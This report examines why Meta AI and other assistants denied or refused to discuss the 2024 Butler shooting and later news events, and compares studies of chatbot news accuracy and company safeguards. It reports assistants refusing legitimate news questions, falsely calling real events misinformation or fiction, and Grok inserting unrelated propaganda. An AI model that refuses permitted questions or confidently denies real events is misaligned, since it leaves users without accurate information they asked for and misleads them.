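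The experts Cercone and Swann interviewed did not believe that Google or Meta was intentionally favouring a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that doing so could bring "political blowback" and damage the companies' businesses. That risk is a good reason to doubt that Meta's leaders approved such a plan, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few employees let their politics influence a decision about one block. The experts were also judging from outside the company.

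Democrats were making a similar accusation against Musk. Grok, the chatbot on X, had falsely told users that Harris had missed the ballot deadlines in nine states. In a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024), Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that its chairman was pursuing Google and urged him to investigate X as well. If an error that hurt one candidate were enough to prove intent, Grok's answers would prove it against Musk just as Meta AI's would against Zuckerberg.

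### How a neutral safeguard can favour one side

A safeguard can hurt one candidate more than the other even if nobody intends it to. In July 2024, a rule against discussing recent political violence, even one that named neither candidate, would have kept major news about Trump out of the chatbot's answers without affecting news about Harris's campaign, because only Trump had survived a shooting. A voter who got no answer would have missed the same information whatever Meta's motive was.

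Bias could also affect how quickly a company lifts a restriction. Employees who care about a subject are more likely to notice that the assistant still refuses to discuss it. Kaplan admitted that Meta had been slow to update the replies, but no Democratic candidate suffered a similar attack that month, so there is no comparable case for judging whether Meta would have acted faster.

A paired-prompt test can measure such differences. The tester writes questions that match as closely as possible except for one feature, such as the politician's name. The tester then asks the same version of the assistant each question many times, in random order over the same few hours, and starts a new conversation each time so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones. People who do not know what the tester expects sort the replies into refusals, denials and correct answers.

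The attack on Trump had no counterpart on Harris's side, so a test for political bias in July 2024 would have had to use events that resembled it only in part. One such event was the May 2024 shooting of Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, which also happened after the model's training cutoff. The refusal rates below are invented to illustrate the effects of different blocks.

| Question about | Block on all political violence | Block on the Butler shooting only | Block on news about Trump |
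|---|---|---|---|
| The Butler shooting | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The Fico shooting | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Trump's choice of Vance | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Harris's entry into the race | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Kaplan's account predicts the middle pattern. The pattern on the right would have contradicted his account and been strong evidence for the claim made by Trump's supporters. But even a clear match with the middle pattern would not show why Meta singled out Butler, because a cautious manager and a partisan one could have written the same rule. Only internal messages from the time could show Meta's motive.

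The test would also need many replies. If the assistant refused 60 per cent of questions about one politician and 50 per cent about another, ten replies about each would not reveal the gap, because chance alone typically moves the difference by about 22 percentage points. With 400 replies about each, chance would typically move it by only about 3.5 points.

By 2026, researchers were running larger tests with fixed questions. ISD, which studies online disinformation, put 15 general questions about voting and five about disputed claims per state to assistants from six developers, including Meta. The questions were designed to test whether voters got accurate information, not to compare the treatment of two candidates. A joint letter from Rep. Lawler's office (2026) came closer to that comparison in May. Its signatories asked AI companies whether they had audited their models' answers about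 candidates for federal office, and whether they would publish the methods and findings before the November elections.

### Zuckerberg's reported apology

Trump gave his account of Meta's response in a Fox Business interview broadcast on 1 August 2024. He said that Zuckerberg had called him twice. After the shooting, according to Trump, Zuckerberg described Trump's conduct as "really brave" and said that he could not support a Democrat. Trump also said that Zuckerberg had apologised for the treatment of the photograph and said Meta was correcting the mistake.

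Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed the political part of Trump's account the next day, writing on X that Zuckerberg was "not endorsing either candidate". The company did not comment further, so Trump is the only source for the apology. It is believable, because Dani Lever had already apologised publicly for the label. But apologising for a mistake is not the same as admitting bias, and Trump did not say Zuckerberg had mentioned the chatbot.

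### The inquiries in Congress

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 5 August. Lawyers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already told the committee about the outdated protections and the name bug and offered a private briefing, according to National Review's *Google Admits to Omitting Trump Assassination Attempt from Search Autocomplete Feature* (2024). The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, quotes Jordan as calling the bug a "vague excuse" and asking how the public could trust that a similar problem, "whether intentional or not", would not happen again.

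Comer wrote to both companies on 14 August. He told Meta that he appreciated its explanation but still had concerns, and asked for its internal policies on updating the chatbot to include newsworthy events and on avoiding answers the company considers "harmful or dangerous". Those policies should have covered the topic block. He set a deadline of 28 August. The Washington Examiner noted that it was unclear when the replies might become public.

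Two days before the deadline, Zuckerberg sent a letter to Congress, but he addressed it to Jordan rather than Comer. In the letter, Meta (2024) said it had given Jordan's investigation thousands of documents and made a dozen employees available for interviews. Zuckerberg wrote mainly about government pressure over COVID-19 posts and the laptop story, so the letter did not answer Comer's questions.

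Some Republicans soon treated intent as proven. On 9 September Nancy Mace, who chaired a subcommittee of Comer's committee, wrote to Biden and Harris that Meta and Google "chose to limit visibility" of information about the attempt. The House Oversight Committee (2024) published her letter, which cites no new evidence for that claim. Less than four weeks earlier, Comer had still allowed that the cause might be a technical error.

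Mace's request for documents was better aimed, because it could have shown whether officials had asked Meta for the block. She asked for all communications since January between the administration and social media companies about suppressing information. In an October follow-up letter, Mace (2024) repeated the request and complained that the White House had neither apologised for flagging posts to Facebook in 2021 nor indicated that it would stop.

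In a letter of 11 September, Senator Marshall asked the Senate's Homeland Security committee to summon Pichai to a public hearing and claimed that Google "got caught playing politics" (Sen. Marshall's office, 2024). As evidence, he cited Google's admission that its systems were out of date and a report by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, alleging more than 40 earlier cases of election interference. Rand Paul, one of the two senators he wrote to, became the committee's chairman in 2025, but there is no sign that the hearing took place.

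As of early October 2026, no reply from Meta to Comer and no committee finding about the chatbot was publicly known. Jordan wrote to Alphabet again on 30 October 2024, but he raised a new complaint, about how YouTube and Google Search had treated Joe Rogan's interview with Trump (House Judiciary Committee, 2024).

*The GOP Is Refusing to Interrogate Trump's Big Tech Allies* (2025), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, offers a political reason for the loss of interest. It notes that Republicans left Meta and X out of an Oversight Committee hearing on online radicalisation planned for October 2025, and attributes this to the companies' ties to Trump. The hearing was not about chatbots, so it is weak evidence of why the Butler inquiry produced nothing public. Meta has since faced pressure from the other party too. In an August 2026 letter to the company, California Democrat Kevin Mullin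 warned that AI can be used to mass-produce fabricated political content that deceives voters, particularly on Facebook and Instagram (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, 2026).

### The America.gov chatbot

In September 2026 a government chatbot also prompted suspicions of political bias, this time that someone was protecting Trump. On 29 September Trump launched America.gov, a website whose chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. The chatbot soon contradicted him by telling users that Biden had won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot now declined "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him. The next day it refused to give "analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot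 pulls back from debunking Trump*.

The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* inferred that an official had altered the chatbot. The magazine found that the chatbot had also started refusing questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, though a guide to government services should be able to answer them.

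But the replies were inconsistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer her on the morning of 30 September but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time her article appeared, she was again getting answers like the original ones. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told her that a model may by chance apply a vague rule about politics one time and not the next, that Gemini and Grok may treat a question differently, and that the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

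Those explanations account for the inconsistency better than for the sudden start of refusals on several subjects. A new instruction that took effect unevenly and that someone later withdrew or softened would explain both. Even if there was such an instruction, it could have been meant to keep a guide to public services out of politics or to spare the president embarrassment. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that the replies could result from chance or from guardrails that match what Trump or his party wants.

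Outsiders had even less evidence than in Meta's case, since Meta had admitted to its block. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails. The chatbot told her, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions."

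## How have other assistants, and later versions of Meta AI, handled breaking news?

ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave false answers about the Butler shooting in the hours after it. By February 2026 the best assistants could correctly answer more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news, but a month earlier ChatGPT and Perplexity had denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Researchers have published very little on how later versions of Meta AI handle breaking news.

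### Rival assistants in July 2024

The Washington Post questioned five assistants as four political stories broke: the shooting on 13 July, Trump's choice of J.D. Vance on 15 July, Biden's positive coronavirus test on 17 July and his withdrawal from the race on 21 July. The Post reported only some of the answers, and none from Gemini on the shooting or the withdrawal, though it found that Gemini could sometimes answer questions about the news.

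| Assistant | The shooting | Biden's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied it five hours later; correct by the next day | Wrong at first; correct an hour later |
| Perplexity | "No reports" of anyone being shot; correct later that day | Still listed Biden as a candidate |
| Copilot | Not reported | Correct almost at once, but would not say who was running |
| Meta AI | Had nothing recent or credible | Not reported |

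ChatGPT called the reports of an assassination attempt misinformation at about 11 p.m., nearly four hours after the district attorney had confirmed two deaths. OpenAI told the Post that ChatGPT was not a real-time product, which explains why it lacked the news but not why it called the news false.

Perplexity made a different mistake. Asked "Was Trump shot?", it said there were no reports of any injury, but it described other parts of the incident accurately and linked to its sources. It had evidently searched and found pages about the rally, and it may have relied on the earliest ones, since the Secret Service's first statement mentioned only an "incident" and said that Trump was safe.

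By 14 July, the day after the shooting, ChatGPT described the attempt correctly and advised users to check other sources. But when Business Insider compared assistants on 31 July, ChatGPT again denied that the attempt had happened. Each answer probably depended on whether ChatGPT ran a search, because a model already trained on news of the shooting by 14 July should still have described it correctly on 31 July. The two outlets may also have used different versions of ChatGPT.

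Anthropic's assistant, Claude, told Business Insider that the assassination attempt might have happened after its training data ended. Claude could give this answer without a search, but a single reply doesn't show how reliably it would have done so.

Microsoft's Copilot tended to have correct information first, even though Microsoft was sending election questions to its Bing search engine as a precaution. On 21 July, Copilot declined to say who was running for president but correctly answered direct questions about Biden's withdrawal. A company could therefore restrict political questions and still keep its assistant up to date, although the restriction also blocked a harmless question.

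Meta AI very likely used live search to get Vance's name for its deleted answer about him, because Trump chose him more than six months after the training cutoff of Meta's model. If so, search was working for at least some political news within days of the shooting. That makes a general breakdown of search a less likely explanation for the later denials, though Meta could still have turned search off for questions about Butler.

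### Meta AI and the new president

On 23 January 2025, three days after Trump's inauguration, Meta AI still named Biden as president. Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025) quotes a reply whose first sentence named Biden as the current president, but whose second gave 20 January as the date Trump took the oath.

This reply contains the correct information, so missing information can't explain the error. The model had probably received a search result and added it to its old answer even though the two conflicted. The Butler denials more likely came from a model without search results, so Meta had to solve at least two problems. It had to get current news to the model, and it had to make the model use that news over conflicting training data. Unlike the July shooting, the inauguration had a date fixed long in advance, so Meta had time to prepare for it.

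A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta had opened a "site event", its emergency procedure for urgent faults. It was at least the third that week connected with the change of president. In another, Facebook and Instagram re-followed Trump's and Vance's accounts for some users who had unfollowed them. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, did not comment on the emergency procedure, so that part of the account depends on one unnamed source. He said that all generative AI systems sometimes return outdated results. Kaplan had similarly called hallucination an industry-wide problem.

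The error is hard to explain as deliberate bias. Zuckerberg had just attended the inauguration, and Meta was trying to improve its relations with Trump, so it had good reason to want its assistant to name the right president.

### How often do assistants get the news wrong?

Two large studies measured errors across many news subjects, but neither included Meta AI. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led the first, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

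They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31 per cent. A true statement could count as a significant problem if the link beside it did not support it. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, far more than the others, almost entirely because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of their answers.

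The broadcasters ran the study and supplied the journalists who judged the answers. They have a stake in the results because they want regulators to act and more control over how AI companies use their reporting. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favouring one company over another, but the journalists could still have judged all of them too strictly. The project teams did check that the journalists had evidence for each significant problem.

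The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's samples with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, and chance alone would typically move the difference in accuracy problems by about 4 points. The BBC used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, so the improvement may be larger than the figures suggest.

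Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round appears to have come out by early October.

The second study is *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. It covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health, the economy and other subjects. About 30 per cent of the answers contained a factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate, at 9 per cent, followed by Gemini at 25, Claude at 41 and Grok at 43.

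Answers about elections were worse. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, and nearly 52 per cent of Grok's did, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI claims that 90 per cent of election answers failed, but it also counts political slant and poor choice of sources as failures.

Forum AI, which ran the study, is a company that evaluates AI models, so it benefits when people think such evaluations are needed. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to head news partnerships at Meta. The company graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time. If even some of the remaining disagreements were about facts, they could greatly change a rate as low as ChatGPT's 9 per cent. Anthropic asked to review the underlying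 data, and the other three companies did not comment to Bloomberg.

### Why an error rate is not a denial rate

Neither study counted how often an assistant denied a real event, because denials were grouped with other errors, such as wrong dates and misquoted politicians. In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini claimed that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67 per cent, when the approved average increase was about 22 per cent. That could mislead someone buying insurance, but Gemini exaggerated the increase rather than denying it.

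The EBU's report includes a few cases similar to Meta AI's denial of the Butler shooting. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in late May 2025, more than a month after his death. Copilot contradicted itself by giving the date of his death in the same answer, much as Meta AI contradicted itself about Biden.

Two NASA astronauts spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When two broadcasters, Finland's Yle and Portugal's RTP, asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it told both that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. As in the replies about Butler and Maduro, the assistant invented a reason for the user's supposed mistake.

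The question about the astronauts was one of the easiest in the study. Excluding sourcing, 16 per cent of the answers to it had a significant problem, compared with 47 per cent for a question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. An assistant can easily get a changing death toll wrong without denying the earthquake, so these rates are a poor guide to which questions assistants answered with denials.

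The study probably also made denials less likely than they are in ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a named broadcaster's reporting where possible, which is a strong hint to search. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few of the stories were still developing when they tested the assistants, as the EBU acknowledges.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. If a company removes refusals, its users get more correct answers when the search works but lose a protection against false denials when it fails.

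### Tests on the day's own news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots under conditions closer to those of a breaking story. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers made multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six models with search turned on, usually within 24 hours of the article's publication.

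Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6 per cent of the time, followed by Grok 4 (95.0), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4), OpenAI's GPT-5 (85.0) and OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-4o mini (69.0). Every model did worst in Hindi, partly because searches often returned English pages that gave different details from the Hindi article.

Suzgun and colleagues also repeated the American and Canadian questions with search turned off. Accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. This was still above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, because many questions concerned people and disputes already covered in the models' training data. The drop shows that an assistant can be much less accurate when it fails to search, even when the right answer is among five choices it is given.

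Search was still the main source of error when it was on. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5 per cent of the mistakes to a failure to find relevant pages or to the use of a page with different details. The model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs in only 8.2 per cent. ChatGPT users had complained of similar behaviour in January, when the chatbot reportedly dismissed their screenshots about Maduro.

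These results provide little evidence about denials, because each question was worded as if the event had happened and asked for a detail such as a place or a number. Even a model that would otherwise have denied the event had to choose an answer. Unlike "Was Trump shot?", the questions also gave the date, which is a hint to search.

High average accuracy can also hide occasional failures to search. Suppose an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time when it searches and 55 per cent when it does not. If it wrongly skips the search for one question in twenty, its overall accuracy falls only to 93 per cent, though the added errors could include a denial of the day's biggest story.

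Multiple choice also inflated the models' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues tested both formats on a single day in April, accuracy was about 87 per cent with answer options and about 71 per cent without them.

A further test added false details to questions about real events. Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions fell to between 19 and 70. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64 per cent of the time. The reverse happened with Butler, where the user's premise was true and Meta AI rejected it. A company could raise its model's score on this test by making the model more suspicious of users, but the model might then deny more real events.

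No company appears to have commissioned the study. Most of the researchers were at Stanford University, and Suzgun held a fellowship from Google. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and came first, but the researchers estimate that writing them gave it an advantage of at most about one point.

### The shooting of 25 April 2026

A shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner was unusually similar to the one in Butler. At about 8:36 p.m. on 25 April 2026, an armed man charged through a Secret Service checkpoint at the Washington Hilton, where Trump was attending the dinner. *Fact-checking falsehoods after shooting in hotel hosting correspondents’ dinner Trump attended* (Sherman, 2026) reports that officers exchanged fire with the man and arrested him. A bulletproof vest saved one officer, and Trump was unhurt.

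False reports again spread at once. X users claimed the attack was staged, and a CNN reporter posted that the suspect was dead, then corrected herself ten minutes later. An assistant that searched the web that evening would have had to handle much the same mix of news and rumour as in July 2024.

There appears to be no systematic test of how assistants handled the shooting. The closest is an informal trial in *Using Gemini 3 & Gemini Deep Research* (2026) by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news. At 5:15 p.m. the next day, the project asked two Gemini products for a full report on the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search on, described the shooting, the suspect and the injured officer, and cited sources. It made at least one small mistake, placing the CBS presenter Margaret Brennan on a CNN programme.

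The trial shows that Gemini could summarise the news nearly 21 hours after the shots. But ChatGPT was also right about Butler by the following day, so a similarly late test in 2024 would have missed its earlier denial. The prompt also stated that there had been a shooting "last night" and asked for details, which left little doubt that the model should search. To learn whether assistants had improved since Butler, someone would have had to ask several of them that evening whether anything had happened at the dinner.

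Newer models may also confuse a later attack on Trump with the one in Butler, a mistake that was impossible in 2024. Their training text can include Butler, so a model that doesn't search could answer a question about "the attempt on Trump" with an accurate account of the wrong attack, and a user in a hurry might not notice.

### What can be compared over time?

The tests differ too much for their figures to form a single trend.

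| Test | Assistants | Questions | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, July 2024 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity | A few on breaking stories | Reporters | No overall rate |
| EBU, May to June 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 30, asked by 22 broadcasters | Journalists | 20% with a significant accuracy problem |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's models | 2,100 multiple-choice | Software with an answer key | 88% correct |
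| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | 3,136 on many subjects | AI judges | 30% with a factual error |

Even the rankings change from one test to another. Claude beat GPT-5 by about five points in the multiple-choice test, but Forum AI found errors in 41 per cent of Claude's answers and only 9 per cent of ChatGPT's. The companies had released new versions in the meantime, and the scoring also differs. A multiple-choice answer contains one claim. If a written answer contains 20 claims and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. An assistant that writes more can therefore look less accurate even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

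Accuracy on recent news has probably improved. The BBC's two rounds are weak evidence of this. Suzgun and colleagues compare their results with RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes. The best systems scored roughly 60 per cent on that test in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, while the leading models in Suzgun and colleagues' test reached about 95 per cent on fresher news. They treat the comparison only as a sign of the direction of change, because the questions differed.

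No comparable evidence shows whether denials of real events have become rarer. ChatGPT denied the Butler shooting in July 2024 and the capture of Maduro in January 2026, so it was still making this error eighteen months later, after new models had been released. But both cases became public because the answers were wrong, and nobody counted the correct answers that other users received on the same days.

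Evidence about how assistants handle breaking news is scarcest for Meta AI. After its error about Biden in January 2025, the main public evidence comes from tests of other things, such as ISD's questions about voting and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complains that no independent public-interest body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate and timely, and is building its own benchmark.

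## What can a company do when an event is newer than its model?

Retraining a large model is far too slow to keep up with the news. For events after the training cutoff, a company instead has to control which questions reach the model, what text accompanies them and which answers users see. There are seven main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the user sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
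| Topic block | A question on a listed subject | A stock refusal | It misses reworded questions and can outlast its purpose |
| Output filter | Certain words or claims in a finished answer | An answer that vanishes, or a notice in its place | It deletes correct answers and misses some false ones |
| Redirection | A question on a listed subject | Links to news or search results | The links may lead to false stories, or to nothing |
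| Compulsory live search | Any question that might concern recent news | An answer with sources, after a short wait | The search may find a hoax, or nothing |
| Hand-written fact | Nothing, since the model gets it in every conversation | An ordinary answer | It goes out of date, and the model may ignore it |
| Instruction neither to confirm nor deny | A claim about something after the cutoff | A statement that the assistant cannot know | The model may not follow it |
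| Standing disclaimer | Nothing, since it accompanies every answer | A general warning about mistakes | It does not show which answers are wrong |

### Blocks, filters and redirection

Staff can block a topic while the first reports are still coming in, because they only need a way to recognise the subject, not information about the event. A rule that matches "Trump" and "assassination" would catch most plain questions about the Butler shooting, but not "Did someone shoot at the Republican candidate?" A rule that matches any mention of a shooting would catch that question, but would also block questions about the shooting of Abraham Lincoln.

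Meta could easily have made its generic reply less misleading. A reply such as "We have paused answers about this shooting while reports conflict" would have been just as cautious, and users would have known that there had been a shooting.

An output filter can use information that is not available when the question arrives, such as what the answer claims and whether the assistant ran a search. It could block any answer claiming that an event did not happen if the assistant had not searched. If the July 2024 denials came from a model answering without search results, this rule would have stopped them. But without a search, it would also block the true statement that Trump did not stage the attack. A filter based on subject alone can also remove correct answers, as happened when one deleted Meta AI's answer about Vance.

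Redirection may not be safer than either alternative, even though it gives the user real news pages. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, so sending their users to a page of links could have misled more of them.

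The experiment concerned propaganda, some of it obscure. But by the morning of 14 July, a search for the Butler shooting would have returned plenty of good reporting, and redirecting Meta AI's users to it would have served them well.

Microsoft used a narrow form of redirection after the experiment. NPR told the company which queries had produced bad AI summaries in its Bing search engine, and Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This removed the known errors but doesn't protect against new false stories.

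### Facts and instructions in the prompt

A company can also supply facts that its model might otherwise get wrong in a system prompt, a standing text that accompanies every conversation. For example, in *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic publishes its instructions for its assistant Claude. One is to recommend a different eating-disorder helpline from the National Eating Disorders Association's, because that one has closed permanently.

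Meta could have done the same in July 2024 with two sentences stating that a gunman had shot at Trump in Butler on 13 July, and that Trump had survived but a spectator had died. The model would then have had the main facts even if a user worded the question oddly or search was switched off. This is probably the easiest remedy for a single very famous event.

Adding information to a model's prompt does not guarantee a correct answer, as Meta AI's contradictory reply about Biden in January 2025 shows. Staff also have to keep the text up to date. In April 2026, Anthropic's prompt described Claude Opus 4.7 as its most advanced model, but that was no longer true by September.

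Hand-written facts also give whoever writes them a lot of power. In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorised modification". Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, was especially worried about Grok's instructions to give "pre-authorised answers" on very sensitive matters. Publishing the prompt, as Anthropic does, at least lets outsiders look for such instructions.

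A company can tell the model how to treat claims it cannot check, which covers the many events that nobody has written into the prompt. Anthropic's April 2026 instructions say that Claude "avoids agreeing with or denying claims about things that happened after January 2026". Anthropic's later *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says that Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-Jun 2026 claims it can't verify without search". Both versions tell Claude to direct the person to web search.

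The prompt also includes the current date and an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from today. A model that has both dates can infer that its training text could not have covered the event, which corrects the faulty step in the earlier Bayes example.

Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem early. *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates*, a blog post by the software company PromptLayer that paraphrases the changes, reports that by November 2024 Anthropic was using the system prompt to instruct Claude never to call events after its training cutoff unverified, rumours, alleged or inaccurate. ChatGPT had called the Butler shooting misinformation four months earlier. The post also reports that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced an instruction to tell users about the cutoff with one to search automatically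 for current news.

According to the current edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published wording is one version, used for some chats with web search turned off, and does not apply when other companies build products on Claude. The wording also doesn't show how often Claude follows it. A tester could measure this by turning search off and asking about 100 real events and 100 invented ones, all equally plausible and dated after the model's cutoff. The model could not tell them apart, so it should neither confirm nor deny any of them, and each denial of a real event would count as a Butler-type error.

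If Claude followed the instruction literally, it would neither confirm nor deny even an absurd rumour. That is still better than denying a real attack, and a model can say that a claim sounds unlikely without ruling it out.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is less helpful here. NPR quotes its instruction to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". That is good advice when such sources exist, but it does not cover what ChatGPT should write when an attack is twenty minutes old and the police have not made a statement, or when the assistant has not searched.

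The weakest of the written safeguards is a standing disclaimer. Microsoft told NPR that it informs people they are using AI and encourages them to check sources. Such a notice accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. The false denial that the New York Post received from Meta AI came with a general warning about mistakes. About a third of American adults who get news from chatbots struggle to separate true claims from false ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). A warning that appeared only when the assistant had not searched would be much more useful, because it would distinguish those answers from ones based on a search.

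### Compulsory search and the rabies story

If a company requires the assistant to run a live search, the assistant can't wrongly choose to answer without one. The quality of the answer then depends on what the search finds.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search assistant told users that Trump had died of rabies, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Users had reportedly planted the story online. A stricter rule about searching would probably have prevented Meta AI's denials but could not have prevented this error if the false story came from the search results.

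A new hoax, such as a claim that the president has rabies, is hard for a search engine to handle because no one has published anything contradicting it yet. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study of Russian disinformation, uses the term "data void" for a topic on which reputable information is scarce. Its researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots in April 2025. Only 34 cited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, and almost all of those answered narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered.

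A well-designed assistant could still have rejected the rabies story. If a president had died, every large news agency would have reported it within hours, so finding the claim only on obscure pages is strong evidence that it is false. Treating missing reports as evidence is sound when the assistant has a working search of today's news, but it goes wrong when a model relies on old training text.

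A company could have its assistant confirm a major event only when two established news organisations have reported it separately. That rule would have stopped the rabies story, but it would also have delayed some true news in the first hour or so after the Butler shooting. In the meantime, the assistant could have told users that the Secret Service had confirmed an incident and that reports of a shooting were still coming in.

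In that first hour, false claims can spread before accurate reporting is available. NewsGuard (2025) found in its June audit that chatbots struggled when this happened. The claims it tested included some about the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, an event much like the Butler shooting in this respect.

### Refusals against errors, in 1,000 questions

Whether a company should block a subject or use live search depends on how often each method fails. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a recent event. If a topic block misses 2 per cent of the questions, and the model answers each of those by denying the event, 980 people get a refusal, 20 get a denial and none gets a correct answer. If the company uses live search instead, with an error rate of 10 per cent, 900 people get a correct answer and 100 get a false one.

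The block gives 80 fewer false answers than the search, but also 900 fewer correct ones. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a false answer −*c*, the block scores −20*c* and the search scores 900 − 100*c*. These are equal when *c* is 11.25, so search is the better choice unless a false answer does more than about eleven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The error rate of search should fall as officials confirm the facts and news organisations correct early mistakes. The rates below are invented.

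| Time since the event | Search error rate | Correct | False | Search beats the block if a false answer costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 60% | 400 | 600 | 0.7 points |
| Same evening | 30% | 700 | 300 | 2.5 points |
| Next day | 10% | 900 | 100 | 11 points |
| Two weeks | 2% | 980 | 20 | Any amount |

On these figures, a block is easy to defend in the first half hour. By the second week, it gives the same number of false answers as search and withholds 980 correct ones, so even a company that cared only about avoiding falsehoods would have no reason to keep it.

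The comparison treats all false answers as equally bad, which makes search look worse than it should. An assistant that has found real news stories would probably make most of its errors on details, such as the number of people wounded. If only a tenth of the 100 false answers denied the event, search would produce 10 denials. The block would produce at most 20, because not every question that gets past it leads to a denial.

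Combining search with permission to say "I cannot confirm this" would do better than either alone. Suppose the assistant gives that reply in 60 of the 100 cases where it would have been wrong, and in 50 where it would have been right. It then gives 850 correct answers, 110 admissions of uncertainty and 40 false answers. This scores better than plain search if the penalty for a false answer is more than about 0.8 points. The block would score better still only if that penalty exceeded 42.5 points.

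### How to stop a block from lasting too long

Kaplan conceded that Meta should have updated its replies about Butler sooner. If a company blocks answers about an event, someone has to be responsible for noticing when the block is no longer needed. No error message appears at that point, and the company's own figures might even look good, because a refusal does not count as a false statement.

That person needs the authority to change the block and a record of why it exists. With an expiry date, the block ends if nobody attends to it. If Meta's block had lapsed every 24 hours unless its owner renewed it, the owner would have had to decide on the evening of 14 July whether to keep it. By then the FBI had named the gunman, so it would have been hard to justify a renewal by saying that reports were confused.

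An expiry date alone could make matters worse. If the block ends while search is still off for the subject, the assistant can go from refusing to answer to denying the event, as may have happened in late July 2024. Before a block ends, its owner should ask the assistant about the event with the block off and check that the answers draw on current sources. If they don't, the company can supply a hand-written fact until search works.

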